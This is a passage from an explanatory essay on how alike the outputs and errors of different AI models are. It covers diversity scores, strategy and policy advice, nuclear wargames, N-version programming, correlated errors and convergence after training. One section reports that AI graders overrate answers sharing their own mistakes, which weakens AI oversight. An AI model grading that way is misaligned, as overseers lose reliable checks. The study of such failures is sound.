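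This kind of effective number is called a Vendi score. To count metaphors, someone first had to sort the answers into rivers, weavers and so on. The Vendi score needs only the similarity of each pair of texts. For n texts, put the similarities in an n-by-n table, with 1 wherever a text meets itself, and divide every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are n numbers that add up to one, and they take the place of the shares in the earlier formula:

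V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two identical texts and one unrelated text give eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a score of 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because two of the three texts express the same idea.

Texts about the same case are always somewhat similar, and even moderate similarity lowers the score a great deal. If every pair among sixteen texts has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 15s)/16 and the other fifteen are each (1 − s)/16.

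| Similarity of every pair | Vendi score of sixteen texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |

The readings had an average similarity of about 0.90. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. If the same were true of case readings, sixteen different readings would score 3.9. A panel split evenly between two different readings would score 1.96, assuming a similarity of 0.95 within each half. A score below two is therefore less surprising than it sounds, although 1.69 is still well below 3.9.

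The floor for these readings may also be higher than 0.7, because Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a different embedding model and their texts had the same case, language, approximate length and order of parts. They did not measure how similar two readings with different ideas would be, but their results offer a hint. The average score was 1.64 when the models agreed most on the school of therapy and 1.70 when they agreed least. The researchers conclude that the choice of school explains little of the similarity. But a school of therapy is a framing, and if changing the framing hardly affects the score, we can learn little from the score about how many framings a panel offers.

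Counting the schools measures likeness without relying on embeddings. In the median set, twelve of the sixteen models chose the same school. Depending on how the other four chose, that gives an effective number of between 1.8 and 2.5 schools. If a supervisor had picked four of those sixteen models at random, all four would have used the same school about 27% of the time. The models did not give every patient the same reading, since the most popular school changed with the case and the effective number over all fifteen cases was about 6.3.

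They did neglect some schools. Four of the ten, including cognitive-behavioural therapy, together accounted for 1.8% of the readings. That looks like a shared blind spot, but it could also be sound judgement about these fifteen patients. The study can't settle this because it has no human readings. Its four therapists only rated how plausible the cases were, so it doesn't show how often sixteen therapists would have chosen the same school.

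The settings may also have reduced the variety, because the researchers used a low temperature of 0.4 and switched off reasoning (the working-out that many models do before they answer) wherever they could. But the score for a single model is somewhat too high, because its sixteen readings came from prompts that listed the schools in different orders, while the models in a panel all got the same order. The gain from using sixteen models is therefore probably more than the 0.26 calculated from the two averages.

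An approver can't count on a particular model to be the dissenter, because which model disagrees most depends on the others in the group. In an earlier trial with three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the most unusual reading 67% of the time. Among the sixteen models, it did so only 20% of the time, because two of the added models differed from the rest more often. The measure also doesn't distinguish original readings from poor ones.

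### Research proposals

A research proposal is more like a plan, since it includes a problem and a way to tackle it. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from four companies the full text of 102 papers and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They also calculated the score for hypotheses about different papers, which roughly indicates how high the score can go.

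| Ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| From one model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| From ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| About ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one raised the score by about a fifth to a quarter, and Bisht and colleagues conclude that consulting several AI systems adds little variety. But by their own figures, the ten models may well have proposed several distinct hypotheses about each paper. As with answers to different requests, hypotheses about different papers are bound to be less alike than hypotheses about the same paper. Pairs of hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64 in materials science and 0.69 in biology. That is no higher than Schaeffer and colleagues' figure, measured with the same embedding model, for answers with different ideas.

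Labels show how ideas are framed more clearly than similarity scores do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified, for each, four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, each of which proposed a new idea. A language model then labelled every idea, human or AI, with one of seven reasons the work was needed, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and one of seven kinds of method.

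The models' most common framing was that separate lines of work needed connecting, and they often proposed merging existing methods to do this. The effective numbers in the table follow from the spread of labels that Chen and colleagues report.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas framed as connecting separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas that mainly merge existing methods | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
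| Effective number of framings, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The models' ideas varied less than the human papers in method and much less in framing. The river town's four walls also differ in method but not in framing. The models neglected some moves, such as replacing a faulty part of an existing approach, which made up 9.1% of the human ideas but only 0.9% of those from the two models examined more closely.

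Neither more information nor reasoning brought the models' ideas closer to the human pattern. When Chen and colleagues gave two models summaries of the earlier works' full text, the models' ideas moved further from that pattern. Switching on reasoning raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for one small model and from 52.2% to 59.1% for another. So switching off reasoning in the psychotherapy study did not necessarily make those models look more alike than they are.

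The comparison favours the humans in some respects. Their ideas came from thousands of teams and had survived peer review, while each model answered once. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which invites them to connect those papers. Rewording the prompt did not remove the preference, but every version began with a few papers, whereas scientists often start from a failed experiment or a conversation. A council that gives its planners four old engineering reports and asks for a new plan could likewise be inviting them to combine the four.

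### Advice that hardly changes with the company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested whether models' advice on business strategy changes with the situation. They gave seven models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, seven pairs of strategies to choose between, 50 times each. One choice was between differentiation (selling something special at a higher price) and competing on cost. Others were between using technology to replace workers and using it to assist them, between short-term and long-term results, and between centralising authority and spreading it out.

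The models clustered on the same side of most of the seven choices. They overwhelmingly preferred differentiation, assisting workers and the long term. They varied widely on only one choice, whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues think the models repeat whatever is fashionable in business writing, and they point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded by competing on cost.

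The models might instead agree because differentiation is usually the better strategy. To see whether the advice depended on the company, the researchers ran more than 15,000 further trials, only on ChatGPT, describing organisations from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm in varying detail. The added context raised or lowered the share of answers on the favoured side by 11% on average. Another set of more than 15,000 trials, also on ChatGPT, varied the prompt. No rewording changed the preference for differentiation or for assisting workers by as much as 2%. The other five choices were less stable, largely because of the order of the options. Reversing that order reduced the favoured answers by 19%, a larger change than describing the company made on average.

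A recommendation is evidence only to the extent that the planner would have recommended something else in other circumstances. For the river town,

odds after the advice = odds before × P(planner says wall, if a wall is better) / P(planner says wall, if a buyout is better)

A planner that proposes a wall for every river makes the last fraction equal to 1, so its advice doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that four planners each propose a wall in 95% of towns where a wall is better and in 84% of towns where a buyout is better. One recommendation for a wall multiplies the odds by 1.13. Even if the planners err independently, four recommendations multiply the odds by only 1.6, compared with 256 in the earlier example, where each planner was right 80% of the time whichever plan was better. Planners can therefore agree nearly all the time, and be right in most towns, while an approver learns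 almost nothing from their agreement about which plan is better for a particular town.

This applies to the strategy study only to the extent that the best strategy differed between the companies. Romasanta and colleagues did not establish which strategy was best for each one, and a start-up and a construction firm might both do well to differentiate. A stronger test would describe companies that experts agree should compete on cost, and count how often the models still advise against it. The context trials also cover only one model, and the other six may respond more to context.

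Drafting a plan is also very different from choosing between two phrases, because a draft can set conditions, divide the work into stages or apply different strategies to different parts of a business. When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it frequently recommended both strategies at once. They regard this as a trap, because the two strategies often require a company to be good at conflicting things. For a flood plan, doing both can make sense, with a buyout for the lowest street and a wall for the rest. But if all four planners combined the options, the council would get four mixed plans and no clear choice between a buyout and a wall.

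### Choices of public policy

Models do respond to circumstances on some policy questions. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate a fiscal stimulus, a package meant to revive an economy, from 0 to 100. Unemployment had the largest effect on every model's rating, and high unemployment changed the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 by almost 40 points. But the average ratings differed substantially between models, so a finance minister who approved every package above a fixed score would have made different decisions with different models.

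These models are now old, and a stimulus is an easy case because textbooks link it to unemployment. Still, the contrast with the strategy study suggests that a company's industry and size may not give a model a reason to prefer one strategy, while an unemployment figure bears directly on whether a stimulus is needed. A council might learn more from its planners by telling them how often the lowest houses have flooded than by describing the town's history and character.

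Agreement among planners would also be reassuring if they were good at judging what residents want, but one study gives a council little reason to treat their preferences as the town's. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) had models choose between pairs of real policy proposals from Chile and compared their choices with 3,982 choices by Chilean adults. In the main set of conditions, the models matched the people's choices between 53% and 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Matching individuals is hard because people disagree with each other, but a simple prediction based on each proposal's popularity did better than the models.

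### Different styles with the same omission

In a game, researchers know every available option, so they can see which ones the models leave unused. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each player chose from descriptions of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models played very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated steadily but never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and drastic in games with one, while Gemini 3 Flash was erratic. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models in much simpler games and also found a distinct profile for each. A minister who read the three models' advice in Payne's crisis would have had good reason to think the models were independent.

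Yet none of the models chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action that any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. These omissions were serious in a game about nuclear war, and the models made them even though they could see the options. A planner that drafts from scratch would have to think of a concession before it could propose one.

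The game may have discouraged concessions because it ended with a winner and a loser. Payne did not have people play it, and human players might have avoided the same options. Even so, the result shows that three advisers with different styles can disagree every turn about how hard to push without any of them proposing a concession.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports a larger game, in which eight models played out the dispute over American control of Greenland in 3,604 games with six roles. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. But the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games, and only three of the models achieved this. DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, by following the same five-round approach through Denmark. Whether or not that outcome is desirable, an adviser who used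 only the other five models would not have seen a route to it in these games.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies had several models draft complete plans for a real decision and showed the plans to the people who would make it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) comes closest in form, because it gave users pairs of AI-written plans, but these were steps for answering mathematics and trivia questions, and each pair came from a single model. It concludes that training models towards people's preferences is a poor way to make them helpful, which is a reason for caution about judging a set of plans by which ones people like.

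A proper comparison would need human plans for the same problems, which the studies of case readings, strategy and crises all lack. It would also need a better way to count plans than embedding similarity. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts two plans for solving a mathematics problem as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in expression. Under a similar rule, the four walls would again count as one plan.

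The problems would have to include towns where a buyout would be better than a wall, so that a habit of recommending walls could show up as a mistake. Real councils would also have to choose from the menus and then see the options the planners had left out. If the councils seldom changed their minds, the omissions would matter little, even if the plans were very similar.

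## Whether different models fail on the same things

Similar plans can still protect an approver if they go wrong in different places. Engineers have relied on this idea since the 1970s in N-version programming. Several people separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. The method works only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

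Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. For the experiment, 27 students at two American universities worked separately, each writing a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

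Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so keeping the students apart had not prevented these faults. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight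 and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest.

### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between authors. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. Two authors who work independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs,

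P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so when some inputs are harder than others, separate authors fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 10% of rivers are so hard that half of all planners get them wrong, and that only 1% of planners get any other river wrong. A planner then fails on 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% of rivers. If failures were independent, two planners would both fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of rivers. In fact, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 2.5%, about seven times as many. All four planners on a menu would fail on one river in 160, compared with one in 83,000 if their failures were independent.

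Correlated errors are therefore weak evidence that planners learned from the same material. Four human engineers would also make correlated errors, because some rivers are difficult. To attribute the overlap to shared training, a researcher has to find more of it than the difficulty of the questions explains.

The argument also suggests using planners that find different rivers difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the proof to versions developed by different methods and concludes that diverse methods make joint failure less likely. If the second planner in the example struggles with a different 10% of rivers, the two fail together on only 0.11% of rivers, less often than if their failures were independent.

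### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They had 23 models each write the program from the original specification in three languages, for 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed the 200 trial cases, and 27 of the 48 made no mistakes in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

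Most of the overlap came from one geometry error. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies. In 158 pairs, the two programs were written with different agents and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

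Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. Of the 17,296 trios, 68% never failed, and the others averaged about 416 failures each. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but it didn't help when two members had the circle wrong.

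A larger study from July 2026 was less favourable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested solutions that twelve models wrote to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. It compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the same programs had failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. In absolute terms, five-program votes raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, but the better of the two reached 98% alone.

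Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that failures that look different can have the same cause. In one problem, programs had to determine whether certain squares on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the squares were arranged. Likewise, four flood plans could fail in different ways, with a wall too low in one and pumps too small in another, because all four used the same outdated rainfall record.

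### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions can show whether two models make the same mistake, which a pass-or-fail test of a program can't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on two public collections of exam questions, Helm and HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They then estimated how much this agreement rises when two models come from the same company, share a network design (architecture), or are both more accurate.

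| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, if both guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models share a company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if they share an architecture | – | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

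On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect than company on how alike models' errors were. A council that chose the most accurate planner from each of four companies could therefore get planners whose errors are unusually alike. Different company names also don't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

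Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two independent models would then give the same wrong answer on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the questions they both missed, not far below the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people who took the same tests, so these figures don't show whether models agree on wrong answers more than people do.

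Some shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked wrong and counted as agreeing on an error. This could make more accurate models appear to share more of their errors than they really do. Suppose a test has 20 questions with faulty keys, and all the models answer them correctly. Two weak models share 200 real errors and choose the same wrong answer on half of them, so they appear to agree on (100 + 20)/220 = 55% of their shared errors. Two strong models share only 20 real errors and also agree on half, but they appear to agree on (10 + 20)/40 = 75%. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the effect of accuracy, but they can't explain most of the agreement, since almost every pair agreed more than guessing would produce, including weak models with thousands of real errors.

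Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For questions with four options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3, where a and b are the average probabilities the two models give the right answer. For two models at 0.8 this comes to 0.653, so if they agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance,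 and different wrong answers count as disagreement. But the formula treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument even models built separately would usually score above zero.

On programming problems, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, perhaps because strong models avoid the simple mistakes that weak ones share. They checked the tests against solutions written by people, which makes faulty tests less likely. But they also left out problems that most programs failed, where strong models would be most likely to fail together. The link between higher accuracy and more shared errors is therefore fairly well supported for exam questions but uncertain for other tasks.

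Shared errors also make AI systems less reliable as critics. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others against its own answers, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that models grading free-form answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If a council asked a fifth AI system to rank its four plans, that system could rank a flawed plan highly because it makes the same mistake.

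Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Rejecting some of those applicants may have been correct, because they may have been unsuitable. But firms don't interview an applicant whom every model ranks low, just as an approver doesn't get to consider a buyout that no planner proposes.

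### The co-failure ceiling

A council with four plans can't tell from agreement between pairs how often all four are bad. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of cases in which every model in a group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that no rule for selecting one model's answer can be right in more than 1 − β of cases, because when every answer is wrong, the selected one is too. The limit applies to majority votes and to software that sends each question to the most suitable model.

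A council that adopts one plan unchanged faces the same limit, however well it chooses. It can exceed that limit only by changing the plans, combining them or finding another one elsewhere.

Correlations between pairs do not determine β. Suppose three planners each fail in half of all towns, and each pair fails together in a quarter of all towns, as independent planners would. Every pair is then uncorrelated. The table shows three ways this can happen in eight towns. The first and last come from Chen's proof, and in the middle one the planners are fully independent.

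| Pattern | No planner fails | One fails | Two fail | All three fail | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only in twos | 2 towns | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent failures | 1 town | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Failures singly or all together | 0 towns | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |

The set of plans most useful to a council that judges well can be the least useful to one that counts votes. A council that always recognises a good plan would succeed in all eight towns under the first pattern, seven under the second and six under the third. A council that relies on the majority of planners would fail in six, four and two towns respectively, so it would do best under the third pattern.

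Chen measured the co-failure rate among up to 67 models from 21 companies.

| Task | Models | Questions | Best model correct | All models wrong | 95% interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, free answers | 18 | 79 | – | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

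The ceilings are well above the best single model's accuracy. On mathematics, a perfect judge choosing among all 67 models' answers would be right 94.8% of the time. A council of four of these models can't have a higher ceiling, because any question that all 67 get wrong is one that all four get wrong. The group's co-failure rate is therefore at least 5.2%, and it can't be higher than the failure rate of the group's best member.

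These rates are based on only 17 questions in mathematics, five in programming and ten in science. Grading faults could also have inflated some of the rates. An early version of the grading software misjudged a model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen regraded everything. For programming, Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests, so those five failures are more trustworthy.

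Estimates based on pairs were too low. From the correlations between pairs of models on mathematics, a standard statistical model predicts that all 67 will be wrong 2.1% of the time, well below the measured 5.2%. The discrepancy disappears for groups of two and grows with the size of the group. Chen explains it by questions that defeat every model. If such questions make up a share π of the total, and each of m models fails independently with probability α on the rest, then

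β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

If no model can solve 5% of the problems (π) and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest (α), the co-failure rate is 8.8% for two models, 5.2% for four and 5.0% for ten. Beyond four, extra planners hardly help, because almost all the remaining failures are on problems that none of them can solve.

Even the gain available from choosing among models is hard to achieve. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained software to predict which model would answer each question best. It achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over always using the best model, which could have been chance. A language model that received each question and a description of every model's strengths always chose the same model. Both selectors had to choose before seeing any answers. A council can read the plans first, so it may do better if it knows what to look for.

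### Which differences predict separate failures

A council would like to know in advance which planners are likely to fail on different things. Embedding similarity, a common way to measure how alike models' answers are, compares what the answers mean. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested how well differences in meaning predict separate failures, compared with differences in how texts are put together.

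They measured the second kind of difference with file compression, which makes a text shorter by exploiting its repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 100 bytes each and 120 bytes together, they share many patterns and their distance is 0.2. If they take 200 bytes together, their distance is 1. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes in each text and measured the distance again, to subtract the part that came only from length and the mix of characters.

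They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 requests from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, then looked at the same models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs of models that put their answers together differently gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to how often pairs gave the same wrong answer, with an average correlation of −0.02 after allowing for accuracy.

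The effect is small. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between pairs, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used better embedding models to measure meaning. In majority votes, five-model panels chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. They call their measure diversity of the "generative process", but they infer the process entirely from finished answers, so the measure may partly reflect writing habits that models acquired in the same training.

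The weak result for meaning matters more to an approver. A wall plan and a buyout plan can give the council a real choice and still contain the same mistake about the flood.

### From test questions to plans

Some parts of a flood plan, such as the river's peak flow, the pressure of water on a wall and the total cost, have right answers, much as test questions do. The evidence about shared errors therefore applies fairly directly to them. The mistake that many programs made about the circle was an error of this kind, and a council could miss such an error if it checked one plan's calculations only against another's.

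The plan as a whole is less like a contest problem. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because they are self-contained and have one clearly specified correct result, while real projects add ambiguity and changing requirements. Ron and colleagues' experience supports this, since some of the faults they found came from an unclear passage in the specification. But a test with only one correct result is also stricter than a town's decision, where several different flood plans might be good enough. Four planners could therefore disagree without any of them failing.

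Chen's science questions come closest to the problem of the missing buyout. The 79 questions in the free-answer test also appeared in the multiple-choice test. With the options shown, every question got a right answer from at least one model. Without them, ten questions got no right answer from any model. Part of the difference is luck, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly. The count of ten also depends on how strictly the five AI judges marked the free answers. It was three if one judge's approval was enough and 19 if all the judges had to agree. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if models can recognise answers that they don't produce unprompted. In the same way, planners might never propose a buyout that they would endorse if the council mentioned it.

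A council can't practically measure how often its own planners all fail together. To be 95% sure that all four fail in fewer than 1% of towns, it would need about 300 comparable towns with known outcomes and no joint failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes a similar argument about life-critical software, where the acceptable failure rate is so low that no experiment can establish independence. Flood plans take longer to test than software, because the flood that would expose a bad one may not come for decades.

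## Where the likeness between models comes from

A council can't wait decades for floods to show which planners fail together, so it has to judge planners partly by how developers made them. The main explanations for the likeness between models are shared web text, post-training that favours typical answers, training on other models' answers, and descent from one base model. If four planners share a base model, the council should buy from another developer, but that won't help if every developer's web text leads to the same plan.

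Most of the experiments follow a single model through its training and measure how much it repeats itself, not how similar it is to other models. Two planners could each repeat themselves every time and still differ from each other, if one always proposed a wall and the other always proposed a buyout.

### Favourite metaphors in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the answers a model gives most often are already in the base model and that post-training only brings them out. To find the stage at which models start repeating themselves, they first gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four open models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of post-training. The table gives the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request.

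| Model | After example answers | After preference training | After rewards for checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the likeness is already strong after the first stage. The Olmo figures support this, but the Tulu figures are less clear. After the first stage, the Tulu scores were barely above Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers with different ideas, and most of the rise above that baseline came with preference training. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which don't follow instructions, so it can't show how much the first stage added.

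The next experiment tested the effect of example answers. Fortier and colleagues trained the base model of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, all in the form "X is a Y". The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the comparisons that models usually make for them. For most topics, one answer was still clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. On average, the most common answer made up 39% of the answers on a topic. The model can't have copied these answers from the 30 metaphors, so they probably came from pre-training. But Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, and their style may have made some answers more likely.

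Fortier and colleagues then added a single example for each topic and trained the model afresh. An example of the most common metaphor raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the example used the sixth most common metaphor, that metaphor's share was only 1% to 12%. Training on implausible metaphors, such as time as a sandwich or language as a potluck, did not make the model use them at all. The researchers conclude that the first stage of post-training can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

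One of their results contradicts the second half of that conclusion. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when they put it into the data five to seven times, so a handful of examples can teach a model an odd answer, although one is too few. Developers' training sets contain millions of examples, and a teacher model that writes many of them can repeat a habit far more than seven times. It is unclear whether the effect depends on the number of copies or on their share of the data. Five copies were about 0.5% of this small training set, and the same share of a set of two million would be about 10,000 copies.

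Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong test, because models converge on many requests that never appear in their post-training data. This is a good defence for a particular answer, such as a plan for one town's river, but a weaker one for a framing, such as treating floods as a construction problem, which models could learn from thousands of examples about other towns.

A single odd example for a topic could also make the model use its most common metaphor less often. When the researchers adjusted all the model's weights, adding one food metaphor for each topic cut the share of nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph from 79% to 32%. The most common metaphors for the other topics fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, and the smaller drops could be due to chance.

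The last experiment used base models from three developers. The models gave varied answers when simply asked to complete a metaphor, including time as a rubber band and as a worm. But each model favoured certain answers when the text opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
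| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The study's best evidence about likeness between models is that all three shared a favourite on two topics before any post-training. Shared web text is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. Web text now includes many answers written by AI assistants, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. In their preliminary analysis, a metaphor's frequency in pre-training text did not by itself predict convergence.

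Later training can also change a model's most likely answer. Llama's base model tended to compare language to a bridge, while the version trained on the 30 metaphors tended to compare it to a map. A base model seems to have several likely answers, and post-training helps determine which one it gives most often.

All this evidence comes from one kind of request on five topics, and the training experiments used one small model and about a thousand examples. Requests for metaphors also have stock answers that people have repeated for centuries. A flood plan has to fit a particular place, so a base model's most likely answers may have less influence on it.

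### The examples used in post-training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give a larger role to the data used after pre-training. They compared three lines of models descended from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its first training stage and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The third line was trained only with rewards, without example answers or preference ratings. The researchers drew 16 answers to each request on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

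| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

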